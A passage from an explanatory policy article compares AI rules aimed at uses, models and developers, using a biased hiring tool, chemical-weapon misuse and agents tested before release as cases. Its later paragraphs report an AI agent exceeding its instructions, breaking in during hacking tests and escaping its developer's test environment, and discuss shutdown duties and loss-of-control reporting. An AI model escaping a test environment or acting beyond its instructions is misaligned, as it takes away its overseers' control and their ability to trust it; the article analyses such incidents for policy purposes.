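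Governments would still need to know how the model behaves. A rule that a person must be able to stop a weapon gives little protection if the weapon mistakes a bus for a target and fires before anyone can react. An agreement between governments would also do little to stop an armed group from combining a commercial drone with a downloaded model.

### Comparing the three approaches

Actual laws mix these approaches, but the differences are easier to see if each stands alone:

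| | Rules for uses | Rules for models | Rules for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The AI Act's high-risk rules | SB 1047 | Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal |
| What triggers the rule | The purpose, such as hiring | Training computation or cost | The company's spending on AI research |
| Who must act | Companies that sell or use AI for that purpose | The company that trains or modifies the model | The whole company |
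| When | Before sale and during use | From training onwards | All the time, including between models |
| Harms it reaches | Unfair or unsafe results in particular fields | Dangerous abilities and tendencies that many applications share | The same, plus theft, sabotage and risky internal use |
| Harms it misses | Unforeseen uses, criminals who ignore the rules, and harm before release | Small specialised models, and faults that appear only in one setting | Small developers, and faults that appear only in one setting |

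A biased hiring tool is the strongest example in favour of regulating uses. Suppose a tool shortlists 60 of 200 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants. Women's shortlisting rate is 20 per cent, two-thirds of the men's rate of 30 per cent. Under a rule of thumb that American regulators adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths suggests possible discrimination. To find such a gap, someone has to compare results for real applicants, which the model's developer usually can't do.

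Rules for large models or developers might not cover the tool, since a small company could train it cheaply and its errors would not count as a catastrophe. Europe's rules for high-risk uses do cover it, but they won't apply to it until December 2027 because programs that analyse CVs are among the systems given extra time (Euronews, 2025). Employers still have to obey ordinary discrimination law.

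A rule about uses comes too late or does too little to stop someone from **making a weapon with a model's help**. Making a chemical weapon is already illegal, and someone willing to commit mass murder won't complete an impact assessment first. A rule for models or developers could require tests and safeguards before release. But the drug-design program that Urbina and colleagues redirected towards toxic molecules was far too small to meet any of these laws' thresholds. Preventing that kind of misuse depends more on controlling who can buy the necessary chemicals.

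**An agent that exceeds its instructions before release** is the hardest case for regulating only applications, because it has no customers and may not yet be a product. The AI Act exempts most research and testing before a system or model reaches the market. Lawmakers could regulate hacking tests as a use and require companies to run them without internet access, but that would not affect how developers train the agent. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a covered model even during training, and the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to plan for risks from internal use.

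The summer's break-ins influenced the federal bill's supporters. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan quotes Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, as saying that an AI's recent escape from its developer's test environment was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But none of the known cases came close to 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, so the power to block a model probably would not have applied unless officials expected much worse to follow.

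The duty to report incidents would matter more, and its wording could determine whether anyone outside the company heard about such a case. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and the break-ins apparently caused neither. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. But it doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could argue that it never lost control of an agent it could have switched off at any time, even if nobody there knew what the agent was doing.
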